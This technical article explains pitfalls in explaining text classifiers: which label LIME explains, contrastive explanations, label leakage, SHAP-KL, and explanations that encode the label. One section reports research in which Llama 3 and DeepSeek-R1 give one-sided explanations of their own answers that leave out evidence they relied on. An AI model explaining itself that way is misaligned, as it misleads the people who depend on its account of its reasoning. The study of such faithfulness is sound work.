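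Now suppose the classifier also has a "neutral" label. The probabilities of "positive" are the same as before, and the other two labels share what is left:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for (empty) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability for "not" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability for "good" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability for "not good" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Weight of "not"** | −0.4 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
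| **Weight of "good"** | +0.1 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

Each row of weights adds up to zero, but the explanations are no longer mirror images, because evidence for one label is no longer evidence against each of the others. "Good", for example, takes probability away from "neutral" on average, so it has a positive weight for both "positive" and "negative".

Selecting words separately for each label breaks the identity. If the user asks for a single keyword, LIME picks "not" for "positive" and "negative" but "good" for "neutral". The remaining weights for "not" are −0.4 and +0.35, which add up to −0.05 because LIME drops the weight of +0.05 for "neutral". In a longer text, dropping words usually also changes the weights of the remaining ones, since LIME refits the surrogate.

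With two labels, word selection does not stop the weights from cancelling. Any set of words fits the probability of "negative" exactly as well as it fits the probability of "positive", so LIME selects the same words for both unless there is a tie. ferret, another package that runs LIME, avoids the problem for any number of labels by keeping every token. In both cases, the weights cancel exactly only if every label's surrogate uses the same perturbed texts, and separate runs normally draw new ones. The identity also does not hold for classifiers that score each label independently, since their probabilities need not add up to 1.

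### The newsgroup posts and the default label

The newsgroup classifier whose keywords included the header words "Posting" and "Host" shows why the label is useful for finding faults. A list with no label would have shown only that the classifier used the headers, which might have been harmless. Knowing which label a word supports gives people something definite to check, such as how many of the training posts containing "Posting" were about atheism. Removing the headers would not have fixed the classifier because, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, it would then have used the names of prolific posters, which are no better as a guide to new texts.

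A more direct check uses a random forest of 500 trees trained on the same two newsgroups. For one post about atheism, the forest gave atheism a probability of 0.586 and Christianity 0.414. In LIME's explanation for atheism, "Posting" had a weight of 0.157 and "Host" 0.132, so removing both should have lowered the probability of atheism by about 0.29. It fell by 0.27, to 0.316, and the prediction changed to Christianity. This is good evidence that the forest's prediction for this post depended on two irrelevant words, although the test suits LIME because LIME also finds keywords by deleting words.

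By default, the lime package explains label 1, which here was Christianity, so its list had the opposite signs. All six words had negative weights, including "Posting" (−0.157) and "Host" (−0.132). Anyone who took the list as an explanation of the prediction "atheism" would have concluded that all six words counted against atheism and that "Posting" was the strongest evidence for Christianity. The words and the sizes of the weights were correct, so nothing would have looked wrong.

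An explanation is tied to the label it explains, which is the predicted label only if someone chooses it. According to lime's documentation, users can do this with the "top_labels" setting. If they set it to *K*, the package ignores any labels they have listed and explains the *K* labels with the highest probabilities, so a value of 1 selects the predicted label. The package's image function explains the top five labels by default, but its text function leaves "top_labels" off.

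The function that returns the keyword list also uses label 1 by default. If the user has explained only the predicted label and that label is 0, the function stops with an error. This is inconvenient, but safer than returning a list for the wrong label.

DIANNA, another package that runs LIME, requires the user to name the labels to explain. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, explains the output that the user specifies. If the user specifies none, it assumes that the model returns only one number. The examples in Salesforce's *LIME for text classification* print the label above each list, "atheism" for one post and "christian" for the next. Printing the label would prevent much of the confusion, whichever label a package explains.

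A larger version of the newsgroup collection has 20 labels, and label 1 is computer graphics. If a classifier correctly assigned a post to atheism, the default settings would explain the probability it gave to computer graphics.

### Explaining the same label for every text

Sometimes there is a good reason not to explain the predicted label. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) studied classifiers that detect unsafe requests to language models. Islam and Surdeanu wanted to highlight the unsafe words in each request, and LIME was one of the methods they compared. They used it to explain the probability of "unsafe" for every request, including those the classifier considered safe. LIME used 1,500 perturbed texts and kept up to 25 words, and they then chose a weight threshold for marking words as unsafe.

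A common threshold makes sense only if the weights have the same meaning in every text. Suppose "kill" raises the probability of "unsafe" in two requests, but the classifier labels the first unsafe and the second safe. If LIME explained each request's predicted label, "kill" would have a positive weight in the first request and a negative weight in the second. Its weight is positive in both if LIME always explains "unsafe". Comparing requests, or averaging a word's weights over thousands of them, requires this consistency.

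An explanation for a label the classifier didn't predict doesn't show why it made its prediction. Islam and Surdeanu use "How to kill a computer process?" as an example of a harmless request containing a word that is usually unsafe. A good classifier would label it safe, but the explanation for "unsafe" might still rank "kill" first. That ranking would correctly identify the word that pushed the classifier most toward "unsafe", but a moderator who read it as the reason for the prediction would be mistaking evidence against the prediction for evidence in its favor.

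In ToxicChat0124, one of the three collections in the study, fewer than 7% of the requests are unsafe. An accurate classifier would therefore predict "safe" for most requests while LIME explained "unsafe". With two labels, the mismatch affects only the signs of LIME's weights, so a user could reverse them to explain the predictions. Reversing the signs would not work for a moderation system with separate labels for violence, fraud and self-harm.

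Islam and Surdeanu found that LIME did poorly at marking unsafe words. With the smaller of two classifiers, it scored 31 out of 100 on AEGIS2.0 and 14 on ToxicChat0124, on a measure that penalises both missed words and wrongly marked ones. A language model chose the words counted as correct, so the scores measure how far LIME agreed with that model about which words look unsafe. They do not show whether LIME identified the words the classifier used, or whether it would have done better by explaining the predicted labels.

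Silva and colleagues instead explained only PrivBERT's most probable label for each paragraph. This also had a drawback, since about 45% of the paragraphs in their training data had more than one correct label. If a paragraph describes both how a company collects data and how long it keeps the data, explaining only the most probable label leaves the other unexplained. Silva and colleagues attribute the restriction to LIME, which explains one label's probability at a time, but LIME can explain several labels in turn, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the photograph.

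### Why this label and not that one

Even an explanation of the predicted label's probability does not fully explain why the classifier predicted that label. A classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, whereas LIME explains how high that probability is, and a word can raise a label's probability while reducing its lead over another label. Suppose a classifier with 20 labels gives a post probabilities of 0.50 for atheism and 0.45 for Christianity. Removing one word changes these to 0.40 and 0.10, and the other 18 labels share the rest. The word raised the probability of atheism by 0.10, so it would count as evidence for the prediction, but it also reduced atheism's lead over Christianity from 0.30 to 0.05.

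A contrastive explanation addresses this by asking why the classifier preferred one label to a particular alternative. LIME can produce one if the surrogate fits the difference between the two labels' probabilities. Because LIME is linear, the weight of each word is then the difference between its weights for the two labels:

*w_j(a rather than b) = w_j(a) − w_j(b)*

This again requires the same perturbed texts, proximity weights and words for both labels. For the version of "not good" with three labels, the predicted label is "negative" and the results are:

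| Question | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Why is "negative" as probable as it is? | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Why "negative" rather than "positive"? | +0.75 | −0.05 |
| Why "negative" rather than "neutral"? | +0.30 | +0.20 |

The word "good" counts slightly against "negative" when the alternative is "positive", but clearly for it when the alternative is "neutral". Both results make sense, because "good" is a sign that the writer has an opinion. The ordinary explanation gives "good" a weight near zero, which hides both effects. With only two labels, a contrastive explanation adds nothing, since subtracting a word's weight for one label from its weight for the other just doubles the weight.

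A contrastive explanation would suit the guitar photograph. Acoustic guitars also have fretboards, so the fretboard that supported "electric guitar" may have raised the probabilities of both kinds of guitar. If its weight were, say, 0.15 for "electric guitar" and 0.14 for "acoustic guitar", it would explain why the classifier preferred a guitar to a Labrador, but hardly why it preferred an electric guitar to an acoustic one.

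Subtracting two finished keyword lists is not a reliable shortcut. For one post in the collection with 20 labels, LIME produced these lists of six words for atheism, which was the predicted label, and for Middle East politics:

| Atheism | Middle East politics |
|---|---|
| Caused +0.27 | fsu −0.06 |
| Rice +0.14 | Luther −0.05 |
| Genocide +0.14 | Theism −0.05 |
| owlnet −0.09 | jews +0.04 |
| certainty −0.09 | Caused −0.04 |
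| Semitic −0.09 | Genocide +0.03 |

Only "Caused" and "Genocide" are on both lists. "Genocide" supports both labels, so its weight of 0.14 overstates how much it contributed to the classifier predicting atheism over Middle East politics. "Rice" has no weight for Middle East politics only because LIME did not select it, so its effect on that label is unknown. To avoid this problem, a user would have to fit the surrogate to the difference between the two labels' probabilities and select the words for that difference.

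The difference in probabilities can also change for reasons unrelated to the two labels. Suppose deleting a word changes the probabilities of positive, negative and neutral from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55. The difference between positive and negative has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15, yet positive is still exactly twice as probable as negative. The word affected only how "neutral" compared with the other two. Fitting the surrogate to the logarithm of the ratio avoids this, because the softmax makes that logarithm equal to the difference between the two scores:

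*log(p_a / p_b) = (u_a − u_b) · f(x)*

No other label appears in this formula. One disadvantage of the logarithm is that it treats a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 as equal to a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 if the other label's probability stays the same. It is also undefined when a probability is zero, as the probability of "negative" is for the text "good" above. A service that rounds probabilities to two decimals will often return zero for unlikely labels.

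A contrastive explanation requires the user to choose an alternative as well as the label to be explained. The second most probable label is usually a sensible alternative, because the classifier came closest to predicting it. Setting "top_labels" to 2 identifies this label. For the post in the table, the second most probable label was Christianity, not Middle East politics. But someone who expected a particular label will want to know why the classifier did not choose that one, however improbable it was.

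## The case against explaining one label at a time

Ordinary and contrastive explanations both require someone to choose a label first. Jethani and colleagues object that ranking words by their support for one label puts the contrary evidence last, so the top few words can make that label look more likely than the whole text does, a problem called label leakage.

In their example, a hospital discharge summary contains "pt denies chest pain", and the patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If an explanation lists "chest" and "pain" but omits "denies", the patient appears to have chest pain and an 80% chance of returning. The percentages are invented, but clinicians usually write "denies" in their notes to record that a patient does not have a symptom.

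They also imagine a clinician starting a shift with no time to read a patient's notes. A model estimates the patient's risk of death at 52%, and the clinician reads only the passages highlighted as evidence for that prediction. The clinician would miss the evidence against it, including information that might have changed the patient's care.

### Three results on leakage

Jethani and colleagues prove three results about leakage, which we can illustrate with an invented collection of 1,000 film reviews. Each review contains "perfect", "tedious" or both, and no other word matters:

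| Review contains | Reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "perfect" only | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| both words | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| "tedious" only | 400 | 40 (10%) |

Suppose a classifier has learned these percentages exactly, so it gives a review with both "perfect" and "tedious" a 55% probability of being positive. Someone who knows only that a review contains "perfect" should put the probability at 78%, because 470 of the 600 reviews with that word are positive. For "tedious", the figure is 25%.

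Let *F(y | x)* be the probability of label *y* given the whole text *x*, and let *F(y | list)* be the probability given only that the text contains the listed words. *E* is the average over all texts. The first result is that a list computed for the true label *y* can predict that label better than the whole text can:

*E[log F(y | list(x, y))] > E[log F(y | x)]*, for some methods and some data

Suppose the explanation is a single word that supports the true label. For a review with both words, the method lists "perfect" if the true label is positive and "tedious" if it is negative. The probability of the true label is 78% given only "perfect" and 75% given only "tedious", compared with 55% and 45% given the whole review. Over all 1,000 reviews, the average log-probability of the true label is −0.36 given the explanations and −0.40 given the whole reviews. The explanations do better only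 because the method used the true label to choose the words.

Users seldom know the true label, so this result mainly concerns researchers who compare explanation methods. If they compute explanations for the true labels and then test how well the explanations predict those labels, a method can score well by leaking the labels into its explanations.

Leakage of this kind cannot happen on average if the method does not use the true label:

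*E[log F(y | list(x))] ≤ E[log F(y | x)]*, for every such method and all data

The proof uses the data processing inequality from information theory, which implies that a list computed from the text alone cannot contain more information about the label than the text does. Explanations of the predicted label are computed from the text alone, because the classifier computes that label from the text. In the example, the classifier predicts "positive" for all 200 reviews with both words, so the method lists "perfect" for each. That is misleading for the 90 negative reviews, and the average log-probability falls to −0.47.

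The third result is that an explanation of the predicted label *ŷ* can still overstate that label's probability for particular texts:

*F(ŷ | list(x, ŷ)) > F(ŷ | x)*, for some methods and some texts

A review with both words has a 55% probability of being positive, but the list "perfect" suggests 78%. For the 400 reviews that contain only "perfect", the probability is 90%, so the same list understates it. The average over all 600 reviews with this list is 78%, but a reader cannot tell which kind of review the list came from. Jethani and colleagues' own proof uses an artificial model with two features and three labels. The predicted label has a probability of 0.5 given the whole input, but given only the feature shown in the explanation, its probability is 0.75 in one case and 0.9 in another.

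All three results show what can happen, but not how often or by how much LIME overstates the predicted label's probability on real texts.

### Preserving the probabilities of all the labels

Jethani and colleagues propose what they call distribution-aware methods, which prefer words that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to those for the whole text. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

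*KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))*, summing over the labels

Here *p* is the set of probabilities for the whole text and *q* the set for the words that remain. The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. The value of a set of words *S* is then

*v(S) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | S))*

SHAP-KL gives each word its Shapley value for this function. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains a neural network to output the values directly. Each text gets one explanation instead of one per label, so users don't have to choose a label.

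For a review that contains both "perfect" and "tedious", the calculation has four cases. With no words, the best estimate is the share of positive reviews in the whole collection, 51%.

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" | KL divergence from the whole review |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 0.003 |
| "perfect" | 78% | 0.134 |
| "tedious" | 25% | 0.204 |
| both | 55% | 0 |

Adding "perfect" to an empty input lowers the value by 0.131, and adding it to "tedious" raises the value by 0.204, so its SHAP-KL score is about +0.04. The same calculation gives "tedious" a score of −0.03. Ordinary SHAP for the label "positive" gives "perfect" +0.29 and "tedious" −0.25.

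SHAP-KL does badly here. Both words strongly affect the prediction, but they nearly cancel each other out, so their scores are close to zero. An irrelevant word such as "the" scores exactly zero and would rank above "tedious". A one-word list would still contain only "perfect", and that list overstated the probability of "positive" before. The reader learns much more from the ordinary SHAP scores, provided both are shown.

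One problem is that the best short list is not always the start of the best longer list. In this review, the single word that best preserves the probabilities is "the", while the best pair is "perfect" and "tedious". Jethani and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which two features predict the output perfectly together but poorly apart, and a third predicts it almost perfectly alone. No single ranking can put the third feature first and the other two in the top two places.

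A SHAP-KL score also does not show which label a word supports. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) raises the related objection that such methods cannot separate a feature's effects on different parts of the predicted distribution.

### The inclusion curve and the results on clinical text

Jethani and colleagues compared ten explanation methods with an inclusion curve. For each text, they kept the *n*% of words with the highest scores, masked the others and recorded the log-probability of the true label. They averaged this over the test set for 13 values of *n* between 0 and 100 and plotted the results. The area under the curve, iAUC, is the average height:

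*iAUC = E[log p(y | top n% of the words)]*, averaging over texts and over *n*

A higher (less negative) area means the top-ranked words predict the true label better. The probabilities come from a second model, the evaluator, trained on texts with random words masked so that incomplete texts would resemble its training data. SHAP-KL also uses the evaluator's probabilities.

The evaluator predicted readmission about as well as the original classifier when both had the whole text, but two models can be equally accurate and use different words. A high iAUC therefore shows that a list contains words useful for predicting the true label, but not that the original classifier used them, which is what faithfulness requires and other metrics try to measure.

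In theory, distribution-aware methods should score highest in this comparison. If the evaluator is perfect and the methods do not use the true label, the ranking with the smallest KL divergence, averaged over all list lengths, has the highest possible iAUC. The experiments covered heart recordings, photographs of the retina, and discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. For the text task, a BERT model (a neural network pre-trained on large amounts of text) predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days. Half of the 5,926 summaries came from patients who returned in that time, and the model processed them in 128-token segments.

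The table gives the iAUC for six of the methods. The label-dependent ones explain the predicted label here. SHAP-S is SHAP with the evaluator in place of the original classifier, so it differs from SHAP-KL only in that it explains one label's probability.

| Method | Distribution-aware | Heart recordings | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
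| SHAP | No | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | No | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | Yes | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | No | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | Yes | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

The theoretical advantage did not appear on text. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from −0.620 to −0.609 for LIME, −0.621 to −0.608 for SHAP and −0.623 to −0.613 for SHAP-KL. LIME and SHAP-KL also differ very little in practice. Their areas correspond to typical probabilities of about 54.1% and 53.9% for the true label, compared with 50% for guessing.

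Distribution-aware methods did better elsewhere. SHAP-KL beat SHAP-S on the heart recordings and the retinal images, and by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday images with ten labels (−1.008 against −1.461). Jethani and colleagues point out that their methods do not maximise iAUC directly, so a label-dependent method can still score higher in practice. The differences on the discharge summaries were also small, with all eight methods they tested scoring between −0.635 and −0.614. The third distribution-aware method, REAL-X, failed to train on that task.

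The same experiments support the result about true labels. On all three datasets, many label-dependent methods explaining the true label produced short lists that predicted it better than the whole input did. SHAP-KL's lists also did slightly better than the whole text on the discharge summaries. This would be impossible with a perfect evaluator, so some of the excess must be the evaluator's error. The excess was larger for the label-dependent methods, and Jethani and colleagues attribute most of it to leakage.

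These results justify a firm rule against scoring explanations of the true label in this way. For explanations of the predicted label, Jethani and colleagues say it is unclear which kind of method to prefer.

### Showing the evidence against the label

The simplest reply to this objection is to show the words that count against the label. The inclusion curve ranks words by their signed scores, so the words that count most strongly against the label come last. The lime package ranks words by the size of their weights, regardless of sign, so its lists can include words that count against the label. For images, however, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that users may want to highlight only the regions with positive weights, and the objection applies to that display.

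Even a signed list may understate a word like "denies". Removing it from the full discharge summary raises the probability of readmission from 55% to 80%, so leave-one-out deletion would give it a weight of −0.25. But "denies" matters only when the text contains "chest" and "pain". Both words remain in about a third of LIME's perturbed texts, and those texts carry a little over half of the total proximity weight. LIME will therefore usually give "denies" a weight closer to zero, and a list limited to a few words could omit it.

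Showing the classifier's probability beside the list would also help. A clinician who sees "55%" next to "chest" and "pain" can tell that the prediction was uncertain, but not why.

With more than two labels, a word can count against the predicted label because it supports one particular rival, but a signed list for the predicted label does not show which one. Explaining the other labels too would show this. Jethani and colleagues agree that users of label-dependent methods should look at the explanations for every label, but they consider this a significant and perhaps unrealistic burden. The retinal task has five grades of disease, so at lime's default of ten words or regions per explanation, a doctor would have to compare 50 weights for one image. With the 20 newsgroups, a reader would have to compare 200 weights for one document. Because a word's weights across all the labels sum to zero,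 the reader could in principle work out one list from the others, but this would save very little work.

A contrastive explanation of the two most probable labels is a reasonable compromise when only those two are plausible. When the probability is spread over several labels, a single explanation of the whole distribution is easier to read, but it does not show which label each word supports.

Some questions concern a single label. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a species of bacteria from growing. A chemist who wants to design a better molecule needs to know which parts raise the predicted probability of stopping growth, so it is useful to explain that label for every molecule. Searching for the unsafe words in requests to a language model is a similar case in text. Jethani and colleagues leave open how researchers should evaluate such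 explanations, since a list scores higher on iAUC when it predicts the true label, whichever label that is.

### Explanations that encode the label

An explanation can also reveal the label through which words it selects, regardless of what they mean. This problem first became clear in systems that train a selector and a predictor together. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the positions of the highlighted words in such systems could encode the prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested one such system, L2X, on images of handwritten digits. The selector passed on a single pixel from each image, and the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits.

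One pixel of a handwritten digit contains almost no information about which digit it is. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's location, which the predictor had learned to decode. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that this outcome is optimal for such systems when the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalises selecting more features. The selector then needs at most one feature, whatever its value.

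To detect the code, they introduced EVAL-X, an evaluator that cannot learn the selector's code because it is trained on randomly masked inputs. Given the same single pixels, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, close to guessing. They also proposed REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections so that it cannot learn a code either. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

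*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in text. In one illustrative example, the selector chose only a full stop to explain a positive label on a beer review. A predictor trained on a random 10% of each review also reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on whole reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so the fragments contained little of the reviewers' opinion. The fragment-trained predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had partly memorised accidental patterns.

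To fix this, they train a third network to search each review for words that make the predictor output the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative.

LIME has no predictor that could learn a private code, so it cannot develop this fault in training. But Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a more general definition that also covers keyword lists. An explanation encodes the label if knowing that the method chose certain words changes the label's probability, beyond what the presence of those words already implies:

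*F(y | the method lists S) ≠ F(y | the text contains S)*

The one-word lists for the predicted label in the film-review example are encoding by this definition. Of all reviews containing "tedious", 75% are negative. But the method lists "tedious" only if "perfect" is absent, and 90% of those reviews are negative. A reader who knows how the method works can infer the higher figure, but the list doesn't show that the absence of "perfect" is the reason for it.

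Leakage and encoding overlap but differ. According to Puli and colleagues, work on leakage concerns methods that use the observed label, whereas a method can encode the label using only the input. They imagine a method that explains a diagnosis by listing the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if a cold is likely. Neither fact is evidence for either illness, but a reader can always tell which diagnosis is more likely from which fact is listed.

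Evaluators do not reliably catch encoding. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used only the predicted label and word counts to list the ten words in each film review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With only these words, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on whole reviews. The lists passed because the researchers treated only a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding. One-word lists failed, with an accuracy of 61.5%.

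The ten words depend on the classifier only through its predicted label, so they do not faithfully explain what it used. The inclusion curve relies on the same kind of evaluator and could also give them a high score.

Puli and colleagues explain why EVAL-X misses such cases. They prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label, but short lists usually cannot reach that score. Among lists that fall short of it, one that encodes the label can beat one that does not. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information carried by the choice of words:

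*STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × encoding*

With a large enough *α* (they used 20), every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. In practice, trained models estimate both terms, and errors in those models can change the ranking.

STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X, a distribution-aware method that had the highest iAUC on the heart recordings. In a task where the colour of one part of an image determined which of two animal pictures set the label, REAL-X selected the correct animal picture but left out the colour. A method that takes all the labels into account can therefore still produce a short explanation that omits something that determined its contents.

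### One-sided explanations from language models

Language models that explain their own answers can leave out the same kind of evidence. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked it for the sentiment about the film and told it to select every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determines whether the adjectives are swapped. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, and any score below −0.69 indicates encoding on this task.

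*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) studied whether free-text explanations mention evidence both for and against a label. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each answer. Patil trained linear classifiers on the same tasks and used their weights to find up to five words in each text that supported the linear classifier's label and up to five that contradicted it. The table gives the share of these words that DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned, with logistic regression as the linear classifier.

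| Texts | DeepSeek's answer | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Correct | 52% | 12% |
| | Wrong | 30% | 21% |
| News | Correct | 53% | 15% |
| | Wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews | Correct | 28% | 13% |
| | Wrong | 21% | 20% |

Explanations of correct answers mentioned supporting words two to four times as often as contradicting ones. We would expect this if the explanations mostly included evidence for the model's answer and left out the rest. But the contradicting words may also have been weaker evidence, since the linear classifier's prediction went against them, so omitting them could be reasonable.

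The explanations of wrong answers mentioned more contradicting words, more likely because of how Patil defined the groups than because the explanations were more balanced. If DeepSeek is wrong and the linear classifier is right, a word that contradicts the linear classifier's label may support DeepSeek's. The explanation would then be just as one-sided, but in favour of the wrong label.

The linear classifiers are separate models, so mentioning their keywords does not show what DeepSeek used. Patil checked the connection by removing words from the news articles. DeepSeek's accuracy was 85.4% after random removals, 84.8% without the supporting words and 87.7% without the contradicting ones. The words therefore had some influence on its answers, but averages over thousands of articles cannot show whether any particular explanation named the words behind its label.

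## The case for similarity-based explanations

Label leakage can occur when a method picks words because they support a chosen label. A similarity-based method does not need to choose a label. It compares the text representation with the vectors of individual words or training examples and returns the closest ones as the explanation.

### Ranking words by cosine similarity

Chen and Ji run each word *x_i* of a text *x* through the network by itself, then compare its vector with the vector for the whole text:

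*similarity(x, x_i) = f(x) · f(x_i) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x_i)‖)*

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The words with the highest values become the keywords. Chen and Ji assume that if *f(x)* is useful for predicting sentiment, the words closest to it should express the same sentiment as the text.

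The method needs little computation. A review with 30 distinct words takes 31 runs of the network, compared with LIME's 5,000. A word on its own has the same vector whichever review it came from, so a user could store the vectors and run the network only once for each new review. The method uses no random sampling, so repeating it on the same review gives the same keywords.

The other advantage is that the network receives the whole review intact. But a single word is also an odd input for a classifier trained on sentences. Chen and Ji's convolutional network (CNN) processes windows of three to five words, and one word fills only part of a window. Processing each word alone also removes its context, so "good" has the same vector whether it came from "good" or "not good".

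Transformers such as BERT make a better version possible. They compute a vector for every token in its context, and classifiers usually represent the text by the vector of a special marker at the start. One run therefore supplies all the vectors needed for the comparison, and no word has to be processed alone.

However, cosine similarity can be misleading in transformers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models with 768-dimensional vectors. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between randomly chosen words. In BERT's eleventh layer, similarities computed without one dimension explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

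The numbers that dominated the similarities were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The dominant numbers correlated strongly with a word's position and with punctuation, so a word could rank highly because of where it appeared in the sentence. Timkey and van Schijndel largely corrected the problem by rescaling each number to have the same average and spread. They studied general language models, and training such a model as a classifier might change which numbers dominate.

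### Changing the prediction without changing the keywords

Chen and Ji's formula leaves out the output layer, so changing that layer has no effect on the keywords. For example, suppose a network's representation has only two numbers, the first for genre and the second for sentiment. Suppose also that the vectors are (4, 1) for the review "a perfect western", (1, 0) for "western" and (0, 1) for "perfect". The cosine similarity to the review is then 0.97 for "western" and 0.24 for "perfect".

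Now attach three different output layers to this network. Each has two labels, so its prediction depends only on the difference between their weight vectors:

| Output layer | Difference in weights | Prediction | Closest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | (0, 3) | Positive, 95% | "western" |
| The same with the labels swapped | (0, −3) | Negative, 95% | "western" |
| Western or comedy | (1, 0) | Western, 98% | "western" |

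"Western" is a sensible keyword for the third prediction but a poor one for the first two, which use only the second number. The method cannot distinguish these cases. If deleting "perfect" set the second number to zero and deleting "western" set the first to zero, LIME would list "perfect" for the two sentiment predictions and "western" for the genre prediction.

Real networks seldom separate the two so completely, because training on labels shapes the representation as well as the output layer. Each training step moves the vectors of positive reviews towards *u_positive* and away from *u_negative*. If little remained in *f(x)* except sentiment, the closest words would usually be ones that express sentiment. This indirect link to the label depends on what information training kept in *f(x)*, and the method does not measure how strong the link is.

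Related work on transformers suggests that the output layer matters in practice. Some explanation methods divide the text representation into one vector for each token and use the vector's length as the token's importance. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) instead passed each token's vector through the classifier's output layers, which gave every token a positive or negative contribution to each label's score. Removing this step damaged the results more than removing any other component they tested, as measured by how far the predicted label's probability fell when they masked the top-ranked tokens.

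In one example from Modarressi and colleagues, a classifier predicted that one sentence followed from another. The older methods marked "or bolted" as important, but those words mattered for the label "contradiction". The tokens had affected the representation without supporting the prediction. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that an explanation that ignores the output layers is incomplete. Their experiments concern vector lengths, so they are only indirect evidence about cosine similarity, which also ignores the output layers.

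A user may see this omission as an advantage if they want to know what the network represents about a text, whichever label it predicts. The keywords can show that a sentiment classifier's representation mostly encodes genre, for example, but they then explain the representation rather than the prediction.

### Chen and Ji's comparison with LIME

Chen and Ji compared the two kinds of keywords on a CNN and a recurrent network (RNN), which reads a text one word at a time. They used three collections of film reviews, each with two labels. SST and MR contain sentences averaging 19 and 20 words, and IMDB contains full reviews averaging 268 words.

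They used each list's SentiWordNet values to give it a polarity of positive, negative or none. A list counted as coherent if it met either of two conditions:

- It had a polarity, and that polarity matched the model's prediction.
- It had no polarity, and the model's prediction was wrong.

The coherence score is the share of test reviews with a coherent list. The second condition is based on the idea that a list without any sentiment explains why the model made a mistake.

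Chen and Ji also tried to make the networks rely more on sentiment words. They removed words listed in SentiWordNet from some training reviews and gave the remaining text its own extra label. The table shows the results before and after this change, which never altered accuracy by more than 0.01.

| Reviews | Network | Accuracy | LIME | LIME, extra label | Cosine | Cosine, extra label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
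| SST | CNN | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| SST | RNN | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| MR | CNN | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| MR | RNN | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| IMDB | CNN | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| IMDB | RNN | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

They tested a second version on the CNN only. It removed words that an automated attack had replaced with synonyms to change the network's prediction. LIME scored 0.68 on SST, 0.65 on MR and 0.78 on IMDB, while cosine similarity scored 0.59, 0.55 and 0.47.

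LIME scored higher in every comparison, usually by a modest amount. The gap was large only for the CNN on IMDB, where LIME scored 0.76 and cosine similarity scored 0.23. A method that always listed neutral words would have scored 0.10 there, equal to the network's error rate, because only the network's mistakes would count as coherent. The cosine keywords matched the prediction in at most 23% of the reviews.

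Chen and Ji's untested suspicion about LIME's tie to the predictions concerns the improvements from the extra training, which varied less for LIME, rather than this gap. Over the nine comparisons, LIME's score rose by 0.01 to 0.05, and cosine similarity's by 0.01 to 0.30. But the two largest increases, 0.30 and 0.24, came from the CNN on IMDB. Without that network, the increases for cosine similarity also ranged from 0.01 to 0.05.

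Ignoring the label also does not convincingly explain the CNN's low score, because the formula ignored the label for the RNN too, and the RNN's cosine keywords scored 0.74 on the same reviews. The difference may come from how the CNN builds its representation. For each pattern it has learned to detect, the CNN keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the text. In a review of 268 words, those responses come from many different phrases, so the vector for the whole review may not resemble that of any sentiment word. This would also fit the smaller gap between the two networks on single sentences, but Chen and Ji did not investigate it.

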